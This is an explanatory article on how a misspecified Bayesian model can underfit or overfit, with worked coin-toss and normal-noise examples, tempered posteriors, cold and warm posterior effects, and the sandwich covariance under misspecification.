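# Bayesian model misspecification as a cause of underfitting and overfitting

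## What do misspecification, underfitting and overfitting mean for a Bayesian model?

A Bayesian model is misspecified when its family of distributions does not include the one that produced the data. Its forecasts can then follow the data too closely (overfitting) or not closely enough (underfitting), so an analyst who knows only that the model is misspecified does not yet know what to change.

Almost every model in use is wrong in this sense. In the review article *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) points out that nobody has time to state a belief about every possible parameter value, and that data with many dimensions, or data from observation rather than experiment, are hard to model correctly. People still use Bayesian methods widely. They need to know which way a wrong model's forecasts err, and explaining that requires some definitions.

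### From prior to forecast

A Bayesian analyst starts with a model family, which gives a distribution $p(y\mid\theta)$ over possible data for each value of a parameter $\theta$, and with a prior $p(\theta)$, which spreads probability over the values of $\theta$ before any data come in. Once the analyst has data $D$, the expression $p(D\mid\theta)$, read as a function of $\theta$, is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior and rescales the product so that it integrates to one:

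$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

The result is the posterior. To forecast a new observation $\tilde y$, the analyst averages the forecasts of all the members, with their posterior probabilities as weights:

$$p(\tilde y\mid D)=\int p(\tilde y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

This average is the posterior predictive. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$, and the prior on $\theta$ is flat. After one toss that lands heads, the posterior density is $2\theta$ and the posterior predictive probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. The plug-in predictive is a cruder method that forecasts with only the single best-fitting parameter. Here that parameter is $\theta=1$, so after one toss the method gives tails probability zero.

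The posterior predictive is a forecast based on what is known, not an estimate of the data-generating distribution, the distribution the data really come from. A reader's comment under *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, a 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, illustrates the difference with a coin that has the same face on both sides. Someone who does not know which face it is should forecast heads with probability 1/2, although the coin's real chance of heads is either 0 or 1. No member of the model family makes that forecast, but it is the right one given what the person knows.

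In the post, Gelman corrects a reader who had described a Bayesian model as a likelihood plus a prior. Forecasts depend on the whole family, including parts that don't affect the posterior, so two families can share a likelihood and still forecast differently. Suppose one analyst tosses a coin ten times and another tosses until the third tail, and both finish with seven heads and three tails. From the same prior they reach the same posterior for $\theta$, but they expect different results if they repeat the experiment, because only the first knows in advance how many tosses there will be.

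### Scoring a forecast

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 2/3 for heads has a loss of 0.405 if the coin lands heads and 1.099 if it lands tails. The plug-in forecast above has zero loss on heads and infinite loss on tails. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, explain that statisticians favour this score because it is proper and local. Proper means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and local means that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Apart from changes of scale and origin, no other score has both properties.

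If $p^*$ is the data-generating distribution and $q$ is a forecast, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the extra expected log loss from using $q$ in place of $p^*$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)=\int p^*(y)\,\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}\,dy.$$

The expected log loss of a forecast $q$ is the entropy of $p^*$, which no forecast can reduce, plus the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q)$, which is zero when $q$ equals $p^*$ and positive otherwise. In a family that does not contain $p^*$, the parameter with the smallest divergence is called the least-wrong parameter, and under fairly general conditions the posterior concentrates around it as data accumulate.

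### What Bayes' rule guarantees

John Aitchison proved in 1975 that the posterior predictive is the best possible forecast under certain conditions, and *An interpretation of a candidate's formula* (Kuboki, 1990) states the result compactly. Suppose $\theta$ is drawn from the analyst's prior, and then the data and a new observation are drawn from the family member with that $\theta$. Averaged over these draws, no other method of turning data into forecasts has a lower KL divergence from the true distribution, and so none has a lower expected log loss.

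If the prior and the model family are right, then by Bayes' rule $\theta$ given the data follows the posterior, so a new observation follows the posterior predictive. The expected log loss of a forecast $q$ is then the entropy of the posterior predictive plus the KL divergence from the posterior predictive to $q$. That divergence is zero only when $q$ equals the posterior predictive, so any other forecast has a higher expected loss.

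A bag holds coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the flat prior describes. Someone draws a coin and tosses it once, and it lands heads. The forecast of 2/3 for heads on the next toss has an expected log loss of 0.637. A person who knew $\theta$ for each coin would have an average log loss of 0.5. The difference, 0.137, is the extra expected loss from not knowing $\theta$, and by Kuboki's theorem it equals the information about $\theta$ that the next toss is expected to add.

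The guarantee applies to the average over the bag. A forecaster who always answers 1/2 will beat the Bayesian on a perfectly fair coin, but over the whole bag that forecaster loses 0.693 per toss and the Bayesian loses 0.637. The guarantee also requires both the family and the prior to be correct, and either can be wrong when the other is right.

### When the family leaves out the truth

Jewson defines a model as correctly specified if some $\theta^*$ exists such that the data come from $p(\cdot\mid\theta^*)$, and misspecified otherwise. He does not blame either the data or the model for a mismatch. An outlier may be a faulty measurement or a sign that the model lacks some component of the real process.

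Suppose a clerk writes down each coin toss five times, and an analyst, unaware of this, treats the entries as independent tosses. If the coin can land both ways, no value of $\theta$ reproduces the distribution of these entries, which always come in identical groups of five. The model is misspecified because it assumes the entries are independent, even though the analyst's assumptions about the coin itself are correct.

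Bayesian statisticians often describe these situations with terms from a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, apply them to a list of candidate models:

- M-closed: the true model is on the list, though the analyst does not know which one it is.
- M-complete: the true model exists and is not on the list, but the analyst has a belief model that stands in for it and uses the list for convenience, for instance because its models are easier to compute or to explain.
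- M-open: the analyst knows the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down.

The boundary between M-complete and M-open is unsettled. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) describes Bernardo and Smith's M-open as the case where a true model exists but nobody can specify it. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) reserves M-open for processes that nobody can even conceptualise, and notes that statisticians do not fully agree on either term. The dispute is about what the analyst can write down, and a forecast's errors do not depend on that. Many authors, including those of *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, therefore use M-open whenever the data-generating distribution lies outside the model family or the list of candidate models. This broad sense is enough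 for questions about forecasts.

The M-closed case, taken literally, is rare. Vehtari and Ojanen's example is a computer simulation in which one of the candidate models generated the data. They add that Bayesian model averaging, which extends the averaging in the posterior predictive to several models, has forecast well even outside this case, when nobody believes the candidates include the true model. Forecasts can also be poor in the M-closed case, because it guarantees only that the family contains the true model. The prior can still be misspecified, meaning that it poorly describes where the good parameters lie. Jewson's review describes a practical difference between a misspecified prior and a misspecified family. In models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, whereas more data generally does not fix a misspecified family.

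### Underfitting and overfitting

To say that a posterior fits too little or too much, one needs something to compare it with. The usual comparison is with the tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power $\lambda$ before Bayes' rule does its work:

$$p_\lambda(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)^{\lambda}\,p(\theta).$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A larger $\lambda$ gives the data more weight against the prior and concentrates the posterior, while a smaller $\lambda$ spreads it out. The same distribution is the solution of a trade-off. Among all distributions $\rho$ over the parameter, $p_\lambda$ minimises

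$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[-\ln p(D\mid\theta)\big]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p),$$

where $p$ is the prior. The first term measures misfit to the data and the second measures distance from the prior, so $1/\lambda$ is the price of moving away from the prior. Nothing in this trade-off requires the family to be correct, and Jewson presents it, with $\lambda=1$, as a justification for using the posterior when the family is wrong.

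Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) define underfitting and overfitting in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, a paper about Bayesian neural networks. A posterior underfits if another available posterior has lower loss on both the training data and new data. It overfits if another has higher loss on the training data but lower loss on new data. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), includes the same material.

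Training loss here is the members' log loss on the observed data, averaged over the posterior, whereas test loss is the log loss of their averaged forecast on new data. Because log loss is convex, the members' average loss on any given data is at least as large as the loss of their averaged forecast. For example, after one toss that lands heads, the flat-prior posterior has a training loss of 0.5, while its averaged forecast has a loss of only 0.405 on the same toss. Training loss can therefore be higher than test loss.

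Coin tosses can illustrate both errors. In the clerk's case, one toss lands heads but the analyst sees five heads. With a flat prior, the posterior density is $6\theta^5$, and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is 6/7. Setting $\lambda=1/5$ cancels the repetition and restores the forecast of 2/3 that a single head would give. For the opposite error, suppose the model family is right but the prior is equivalent to about a thousand earlier tosses, half of them heads. The coin's true probability of heads is 9/10, and it lands heads in 18 of 20 tosses. The ordinary posterior mean stays close to 1/2.

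| Case | $\lambda$ | Forecast of heads | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk writes each toss five times | 1 | 0.857 | 0.167 | 0.751 |
| Clerk writes each toss five times | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.637 |
| Prior crowded around 1/2 | 1 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.681 |
| Prior crowded around 1/2 | 10 | 0.567 | 0.595 | 0.595 |

The test losses for the clerk average over the same evenly spread bag of coins. In that case the posterior at $\lambda=0.2$ fits the record worse and forecasts better, so the ordinary posterior overfits. With the crowded prior, $\lambda=10$ improves both losses, so the ordinary posterior underfits, and by a wide margin, since the floor for this coin is 0.325. (Training and test loss match in the last two rows because 18 heads in 20 is exactly the coin's real rate.)

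Zhang's linear regression examples on synthetic data show the same contrast. The exact posterior can be computed there, so approximation cannot be the cause. The posterior underfitted when the model assumed more noise than the data contained and overfitted when it assumed less.

Zhang also shows why varying $\lambda$ distinguishes underfitting from overfitting. As $\lambda$ rises, the training loss always falls, at a rate proportional to the variance of the log-likelihood across the posterior, so the direction in which the test loss improves identifies the error. The ordinary posterior underfits if some $\lambda$ above 1 gives better forecasts (a cold posterior effect) and overfits if some $\lambda$ below 1 does (a warm posterior effect). The names come from physics, where $1/\lambda$ acts as a temperature.

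The word "available" matters in these definitions because almost every posterior would count as underfitting if it were compared with every conceivable distribution. Suppose a coin has a real chance of heads of 0.6 and its first toss lands heads. A distribution that puts all its probability on $\theta=0.61$ then has a lower loss than the flat-prior posterior, both on the toss already seen (0.494 against 0.500) and on future tosses (0.673 against 0.683), but nobody could have chosen 0.61 without knowing the answer. The comparison is therefore meaningful only with distributions that an analyst could actually construct, such as tempered posteriors. A posterior can also underfit or overfit a single data set by chance. Five real tosses of a fair coin all land heads with probability 1/32, and the posterior then overfits although the family is right. Misspecification matters because it can make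 the error systematic, as in the clerk example, where the repetition makes the forecast worse on average over the whole bag.

### Confidence, and a looser use of "overfit"

Overconfidence and underconfidence are distinct from overfitting and underfitting. A forecaster is overconfident if the stated intervals are too narrow, or the probabilities too extreme, for how often the forecasts come true, and underconfident if the intervals are too wide or the probabilities not extreme enough. Statisticians check intervals by their coverage, the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. In a correctly specified model, under standard conditions and with plenty of data, a 95% posterior interval for the parameter has coverage close to 95%. According to Jewson's review, this no longer holds in general when the model family is misspecified.

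Overfitting can come with overconfidence, but underfitting does not always come with underconfidence. In the clerk's case, the model overfits and is overconfident, since it forecasts heads with probability 0.857 when only two tosses in three land heads. Under the crowded prior, the posterior underfits badly, yet its 95% interval for $\theta$ runs from about 0.48 to 0.54, far from the true 0.9. This posterior is overconfident about the parameter but underconfident about the next toss, because its forecast is close to even when the coin lands heads nine times in ten. In one of Zhang's experiments, a small neural network learned to classify images of handwritten digits under a prior with a scale of only 0.0005 on its weights. The posterior severely underfitted the training images, and widening it further would have made the fit worse.

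Some statisticians also use "overfitting" for any fit that predicts its own training data better than new data. Vehtari and Ojanen explain that such a gap is normal because the score on the training data is a biased estimate of the score on new data when the same observations were used to fit the model. Fresh data, or methods such as cross-validation that hold back some observations, give a fairer estimate. By this definition, nearly every Bayesian model overfits, including a correct one. In the bag of evenly spread coins, the forecast of 2/3 has a loss of 0.405 on the toss that produced it and an expected loss of 0.637 on the next. Yet the family and prior are both correct, and by Aitchison's theorem no other forecast from that one toss has a lower expected loss.

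## How can one wrong assumption cause either error?

A wrong assumption about noise, the random scatter of observations around their mean, can cause either error. An analyst who assumes too little noise overfits by mistaking random scatter for signal, while one who assumes too much underfits by dismissing real signal as scatter. Changing a single number in an example small enough to work by hand produces both errors.

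### Four observations

Suppose a number $\theta$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25, written $N(0, 0.25)$. Each of four observations equals $\theta$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1. The analyst uses the right prior and knows that the noise is normal and independent, but assumes its variance is $v$. Unless $v=1$, no value of $\theta$ in the analyst's model gives the true distribution of the data, so the model is misspecified.

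Write $\bar y$ for the average of the four observations. The logarithm of the prior times the likelihood is

$$-\frac{\theta^2}{2(0.25)}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{(y_i-\theta)^2}{2v}=-\frac12\Big(4+\frac4v\Big)\theta^2+\frac{4\bar y}{v}\,\theta+\text{terms without }\theta.$$

A downward-opening quadratic in $\theta$ is the logarithm of a normal density, so the posterior is normal. Its variance is the reciprocal of the bracket, $v/(4(1+v))$, and its mean is where the quadratic peaks:

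$$\frac{4\bar y/v}{4+4/v}=\frac{\bar y}{1+v}=w\bar y,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+v}.$$

The posterior predictive distribution for a fifth observation is also normal, with mean $w\bar y$ and variance $v+v/(4(1+v))$. The first term of the variance is the assumed noise variance, and the second is the posterior variance of $\theta$.

The weight $w$ measures how closely the forecast follows the data. With the correct $v=1$, $w$ is 1/2, because the average of four observations has variance 1/4 around $\theta$ and the prior also has variance 1/4. Suppose the observations are 0.2, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, which average 1.1. The correct forecast is then centred at 0.55. An analyst who assumes $v=0.1$ centres it at 1.0, close to the average, and one who assumes $v=10$ centres it at 0.1, close to the prior mean of 0.

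To see how these forecasts do in general, average over many draws of $\theta$ and of the noise. The expected squared distance between the centre of the forecast and a training point is

$$0.75+0.5\,(1-w)^2,$$

where 0.75 is the scatter of the four observations around their own average, which no choice of $w$ can change, and 0.5 is the expected value of $\bar y^2$. For a new observation the expected squared error is

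$$1+0.25\,(1-w)^2+0.25\,w^2.$$

The 1 is the noise in the new observation. The second term is the error from fitting the data too weakly, and the third is the error from fitting their noise.

| Assumed $v$ | Weight $w$ | Squared error, training point | Squared error, new point | Stated variance | Coverage of 95% intervals | Log loss, new point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.754 | 1.209 | 0.123 | about 47% | 4.79 |
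| 1 (correct) | 0.500 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 95% | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1.163 | 1.209 | 10.23 | nearly 100% | 2.14 |

With $v=0.1$, the forecast is closer to the training points than the correct forecast is, but further from new points, which is overfitting. With $v=10$, it is further from both, which is underfitting. Both cases also meet the log-loss definitions of these errors, because lowering $\lambda$ below 1 improves the forecasts of the $v=0.1$ posterior, and raising it above 1 improves those of the $v=10$ posterior.

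The two mistakes have exactly the same squared error on new data, 1.209. The excess over the unavoidable 1 is 0.209 in both rows, but its sources are opposite. At $v=0.1$ nearly all of it (0.207) comes from following noise, and at $v=10$ the same amount comes from holding back. An analyst who looked only at the centres of the forecasts and only at new data could not tell which mistake had occurred. The training error would reveal it. (The tie is exact because the prior and the average of the data are equally reliable in this example. Other numbers would break it.)

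At $v=0.1$, the stated 95% interval extends only 0.69 either side of its centre. For the four observations above, it runs from 0.31 to 1.69 and excludes two of them. At $v=10$, it runs from about −6.2 to 6.4, and fewer than one new observation in ten million falls outside it. So the overfitted forecast is overconfident and the underfitted one is underconfident. Log loss penalises the overfitted forecast much more heavily, because an observation far outside a narrow forecast gets very little probability.

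At $v=10$, the forecast is too wide mainly because it includes the assumed noise directly. The 95% posterior interval for $\theta$ still covers the true value about 96% of the time, because the analyst relies mostly on the prior, which happens to be correct. At $v=0.1$, the interval for $\theta$ is wrong too, and covers the true value only 48% of the time.

A wrong prior variance can also move the centre of a forecast in either direction, but it distorts the intervals much less than a wrong noise variance does. If the analyst uses the correct noise variance of 1 but assumes a prior variance of $a$ when the true value is 0.25, the weight becomes $w=4a/(4a+1)$. This gives 0.909 for $a=2.5$ and 0.091 for $a=0.025$, so the squared errors match those in the first and last rows of the table. The forecast intervals cover about 95% and 93% of new observations, respectively. The analyst with the narrow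 prior underfits as badly as the one who assumed ten times too much noise, and is very slightly overconfident about new data.

### The same errors in regression

The linear regressions in Zhang's thesis are a larger version of this example. Each input is a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The forecast mean is a weighted sum of ten fixed curves, called basis functions, which are a constant and sines and cosines of increasing frequency. In the data-generating distribution, all ten weights equal 1 and the noise variance is 1. The analyst sees only five training points for the ten weights. Zhang chose this setup to imitate neural networks, which often have more parameters than data points.

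The baseline model has the correct noise variance and a normal prior on each weight with mean 0 and variance 2. Three other models depart from it:

| Model | Assumed noise variance | Basis functions | Prior variance | Better forecasts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little noise | 0.15 | 20 | 2 | $\lambda$ below 1 (warm) |
| Too much noise | 3.0 | 10 | 2 | $\lambda$ above 1 (cold) |
| Narrow prior | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | $\lambda$ above 1 (cold) |

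Zhang estimated the test loss of each on 10,000 fresh points. The errors are in the directions expected from the four observations, and the narrow prior underfits, as too much noise does.

The narrow prior has a standard deviation of 0.71, so a true weight of 1 lies 1.4 standard deviations from the centre, which is unremarkable for a single weight. But ten weights drawn from that prior would have a sum of squares as large as that of the true weights only about 3% of the time. Small errors in a prior add up when a model has many parameters and few data to correct them.

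The low-noise model is weaker evidence than it seems because it both assumes too little noise and has 20 basis functions where the others have 10. The model can still represent the true mean by setting the extra functions' weights to zero, but those functions give it more ways to fit the noise in the five data points. None of Zhang's models combines 20 functions with the correct noise variance, so the experiment can't show how much of the overfitting each change caused. In the four-observation example, where only $v$ changes, assuming too little noise is enough to cause overfitting. That makes it a plausible main cause here, though its share is still unknown.

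In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) had already tested the effect of changing only the assumed noise. They used Gaussian process regression, which places a prior directly on functions, with a kernel that sets how closely a function's values at neighbouring inputs agree. They drew a function from this prior and observed it at 100 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then fitted the data three times with the same kernel, assuming a noise standard deviation of 1, 0.1 or 0.01. The best $\lambda$ was 1 when the assumed noise was correct, above 1 when it was too high, and below 1 when it was too low.

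This experiment measures something different from Zhang's, although it looks like a clean repeat of the same contrast. Adlam and colleagues raised the prior to the power $\lambda$ along with the likelihood. In this kind of regression, doing so leaves the centre of every forecast unchanged and divides the stated variance by $\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ in their experiment therefore shows whether the stated variance was too large (underconfidence) or too small (overconfidence), but gives little evidence about whether the fitted curve followed the data too closely.

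In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) fitted one data set twice by Gaussian process regression, using the same kernel but different assumed noise variances. With a variance of 1, the predictive mean passed well away from many of the points, because the assumed noise could account for the gaps. With a variance of 0.01, the mean ran through the training data. Which curve predicts better depends on how noisy the data really are.

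Instead of fixing the noise variance $v$ in advance, an analyst can give it a prior and learn it with everything else. In the four-observation example, this would put the data-generating distribution back in the family. This remedy is not always available. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the usual model for classification, where the task is to assign each input to a class, has no parameter for how reliable the labels are. They describe a data set in which a few points have labels that disagree with their neighbours'. If some labels are mistakes, a good model should ignore the odd points, and if all the labels are right, it should bend its boundary around them. An analyst who uses the same Bayesian neural network (a network with a prior over its weights) in both situations must do badly in at least one. Whether the same assumption implies too much noise or too little depends on the data.

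### What more data changes

Zhang also ran the model with too much noise on 50 training points where the original had five, and the cold posterior effect became much weaker. The example with four observations explains why. With $n$ observations the weight on their average is

$$w=\frac{n}{n+4v},$$

which approaches 1 for any fixed $v$. At $n=50$ the expected squared error on a new point is 1.020 for $v=0.1$, 1.019 for the correct $v$ and 1.056 for $v=10$. The overfitting has almost vanished. The underfitting is less than half its earlier size, and it fades more slowly because an analyst who assumes noise of variance 10 needs many more observations before trusting them over the prior.

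At $n=50$, the 95% interval of the analyst who assumed $v=0.1$ still covers only about 46% of new observations, and more data won't raise that figure. The centre of the forecast is nearly perfect by then, but the stated standard deviation is 0.32 and the real one is 1. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) illustrates the same problem for a straight line fitted with too small a noise variance. The Bayesian posterior concentrates around the best single line, and the forecast stays narrower than the spread of the data.

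McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of the first half of this in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. Their result is about $\lambda$, but it also applies to the assumed noise variance, because assuming a variance of $v$ gives the same posterior for $\theta$ as raising the correct likelihood to the power $1/v$. They showed that once the posterior has concentrated near one parameter value, all values of $\lambda$ in a fixed range give practically the same forecast, which is close to the plug-in predictive, even if the model family is wrong. They also simulated 1,000 normal data sets at each sample size, with $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100, and found that the average distance between forecast and truth was almost constant over a wide range of $\lambda$.

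How many observations are enough depends on the model. When McLatchie and colleagues forecast binary events, $\lambda$ still made a difference in some data sets of 100 observations. Bayesian neural networks never meet the conditions of their proof, so the proof doesn't show that a large data set will remove the effect of a wrong noise assumption in these networks. Even where the proof applies, the intervals can have the wrong width. If the least-wrong member of the family has the wrong spread, a posterior that concentrates on it will have the wrong spread too.

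A posterior can be too wide or too narrow even when the analyst specifies no likelihood or prior. In predictive Bayesian inference, the analyst supplies only a rule for forecasting the next observation from the earlier ones. The analyst uses this rule to simulate a long run of future data, then computes the quantity of interest from the real and simulated data together. Repeating the simulation gives a spread of answers, which serves as the posterior. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) shows that this posterior settles on a definite value as data accumulate, but that the forecasting rule alone determines its width. When the rule misses relevant features of the data, the coverage of the posterior's intervals can be 100% or arbitrarily close to zero.

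## What does the posterior learn when every model in the family is false?

When an analyst assumes the wrong noise variance, more data bring the centre of the forecast close to the truth but leave its width wrong. Large-sample theorems explain both results and apply to many other kinds of misspecification.

### Where the posterior settles

An analyst tosses a fair coin but allows only two possibilities, a chance of heads of 0.3 or of 0.6, each with prior probability 1/2. Both values are false. If 100 tosses give 50 heads, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

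$$\Big(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\Big)^{50}\Big(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\Big)^{50}\approx 794,$$

and the posterior probability of 0.6 is 0.9987. If 200 tosses give 100 heads, the odds are about 630,000 to 1. The KL divergence from the fair coin is 0.020 for the value 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3. With each toss the logarithm of the odds grows on average by the difference, 0.067.

The same happens in other families. With $n$ independent observations, the log-likelihood ratio between two parameter values is a sum of $n$ terms, and the average term approaches the difference between their divergences from the data-generating distribution. A value with a larger divergence than the least-wrong parameter therefore loses posterior probability exponentially fast.

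Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values as data accumulate. He called this set the asymptotic carrier. It contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior need not settle on a fixed distribution over them. For example, suppose a model of a fair coin allows only 0.45 and 0.55 as the probability of heads. Both values are equally wrong, and Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, shows that the posterior then puts nearly all its probability on one or the other at random.

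Later work established when the posterior narrows to a single point. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gave conditions that do not require the model to be true, and found that exponential models, which include coin tosses and normal distributions, meet them under mild assumptions. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. This extension required extra conditions on the size of the family and on the prior probability near the least-wrong distribution. Without such conditions, convergence can fail in large model spaces.

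The least-wrong parameter is sometimes a quantity the analyst wanted to know anyway. For a normal family with fixed variance $v$, the expected log loss is $\mathbb{E}(y-\theta)^2/(2v)$ plus a constant, so it is smallest when $\theta$ equals the true mean of the data, whatever the shape of their distribution and whatever $v$ the analyst assumed. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the least-wrong member of any exponential family has the same mean as the data-generating distribution. They add that, in general, the least-wrong parameter has no real-life interpretation.

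A posterior can concentrate on the true mean of the data and still describe most of the data poorly. Suppose 99% of a sensor's readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 1% are failures that read 100. The mean of all readings is 1, while the median is 0.01. A posterior over normal distributions with mean $\theta$ and variance 1 therefore concentrates at $\theta=1$, a full standard deviation from the centre of the valid readings. Jewson attributes this sensitivity to log loss, which grows without limit as the probability given to an observation approaches zero. A few observations that are almost impossible under every model in the family can therefore determine where the posterior concentrates.

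### How sure the posterior becomes

In a correctly specified model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why posterior intervals have the right coverage in large samples. The posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width matches how much the best-fitting parameter varies from one data set to the next. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), proved a version for families that do not contain the data-generating distribution $p^*$. The posterior is still approximately normal and centred on the best-fitting parameter, but its width may no longer match this variation.

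Their result depends on two properties of the log-likelihood of a single observation. Write $\theta^*$ for the least-wrong parameter, and define

$$H=-\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\nabla^2\ln p(y\mid\theta^*)\big],\qquad V=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\nabla\ln p(y\mid\theta^*)\,\nabla\ln p(y\mid\theta^*)^{\top}\big].$$

$H$ measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak, $\theta^*$. $V$ measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$ varies from one observation to another. Both are averages over the data-generating distribution, and both are matrices when the model has more than one parameter.

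For a single parameter, the log-likelihood of $n$ observations near its peak $\hat\theta$ is approximately a constant minus $\tfrac12 nH(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$. A smooth prior is nearly flat over the narrow region around the peak, so the posterior is approximately normal with variance $1/(nH)$.

The real variation of $\hat\theta$ depends on the slopes. Let $s_i$ be the slope of the log-likelihood of observation $i$ at $\theta^*$. At the peak all the slopes sum to zero, and moving from $\theta^*$ to $\hat\theta$ changes their sum by about $-nH(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$, so

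$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i.$$

The slopes average zero over the data-generating distribution and have variance $V$, so $\hat\theta$ has variance $V/(nH^2)$. With several parameters, the comparison is between

$$\underbrace{\tfrac1n H^{-1}}_{\text{covariance of the posterior}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\tfrac1n H^{-1}VH^{-1}}_{\text{real covariance of }\hat\theta}.$$

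Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance, because $V$ lies between two copies of $H^{-1}$.

If the model is correct, the average curvature $H$ of $-\log p(x\mid\theta)$ equals its mean squared slope $V$. The probabilities that $p(\cdot\mid\theta)$ gives to all outcomes add up to one for every $\theta$, so the second derivative of their total is zero. Writing out that derivative shows that the curvature and the squared slope have the same average over $p(\cdot\mid\theta)$ itself. When the data come from some other distribution, the two averages can differ. For a single parameter, the posterior is too narrow if $V$ exceeds $H$ and too wide if $H$ exceeds $V$.

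The theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from one distribution, that the family be smooth with finitely many parameters and a single least-wrong member, and that the prior give positive probability to the neighbourhood of that member. Enough data must also make it possible to distinguish the least-wrong parameter from distant ones.

Suppose an analyst estimates a normal mean from $n$ observations with a flat prior, assuming noise variance $v$ when the true variance is 1. The log-likelihood of one observation has slope $(y-\theta)/v$ in $\theta$, so $H=1/v$ and $V=1/v^2$. The posterior variance is $v/n$, but the actual variance of the fitted mean is $1/n$ for every $v$, so the posterior is too wide when $v>1$ and too narrow when $v<1$.

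| Assumed $v$ | $H$ | $V$ | Posterior variance | Real variance | Coverage of 95% intervals for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | $0.1/n$ | $1/n$ | 46% |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | $10/n$ | $1/n$ | nearly 100% |

Both variances shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so their ratio and the coverage are the same at every sample size. (In the four-observation example, the informative prior held coverage at $v=10$ to about 96%, but coverage also rises to nearly 100% there as data accumulate.) Kleijn and van der Vaart's example fixes the assumed variance at 1 and varies the true variance, which can bring the coverage arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

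Bochkina (2022) explains in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that when the true distribution is unknown, the sandwich covariance is a lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators of the least-wrong parameter. The analyst who assumes $v=0.1$ therefore reports a variance one-tenth of the smallest that any unbiased estimator could achieve from the same data.

For forecasts, the extra expected log loss in this example splits exactly into two parts:

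$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)}_{\text{not knowing the mean}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\Big(\ln v+\frac1v-1\Big)}_{\text{wrong variance}}.$$

The first part falls from 0.112 at four observations to 0.005 at a hundred, and approaches zero as $n$ grows. The second part does not depend on $n$. It is 3.35 for $v=0.1$ and 0.70 for $v=10$, so almost all the extra loss remaining after a hundred observations is permanent.

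One response is to keep the centre of the posterior and replace its width. In *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (2013), Müller studied an artificial posterior, a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting parameter with the sandwich covariance. In large samples, decisions about the least-wrong parameter generally have a lower average loss under this substitute than under the original posterior. The substitute changes the uncertainty about the parameter but not the assumed noise, which forecasts also depend on. With $v=0.1$, its intervals for the mean have 95% coverage, but the forecast intervals stay far too narrow.

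### Errors in both directions within one model

The sandwich variance can also be larger than the posterior variance for some parameters of a model and smaller for others. Suppose the noise has variance 0.5 at half of the inputs and 1.5 at the other half, and the analyst assumes a single variance and learns it from the data. The least-wrong single variance is the average, 1. With plenty of data, the 95% forecast intervals extend 1.96 on either side of the correct mean.

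| Inputs | True noise variance | Forecast variance | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet half | 0.5 | 1 | 99% |
| Noisy half | 1.5 | 1 | 89% |
| All | 1 on average | 1 | 94% |

The forecasts are underconfident for the quiet half and overconfident for the noisy half. An analyst who checked only the overall coverage would find 94% and have little reason to look further. More data from the same source would not help, because the fitted variance is already the best single value for both halves.

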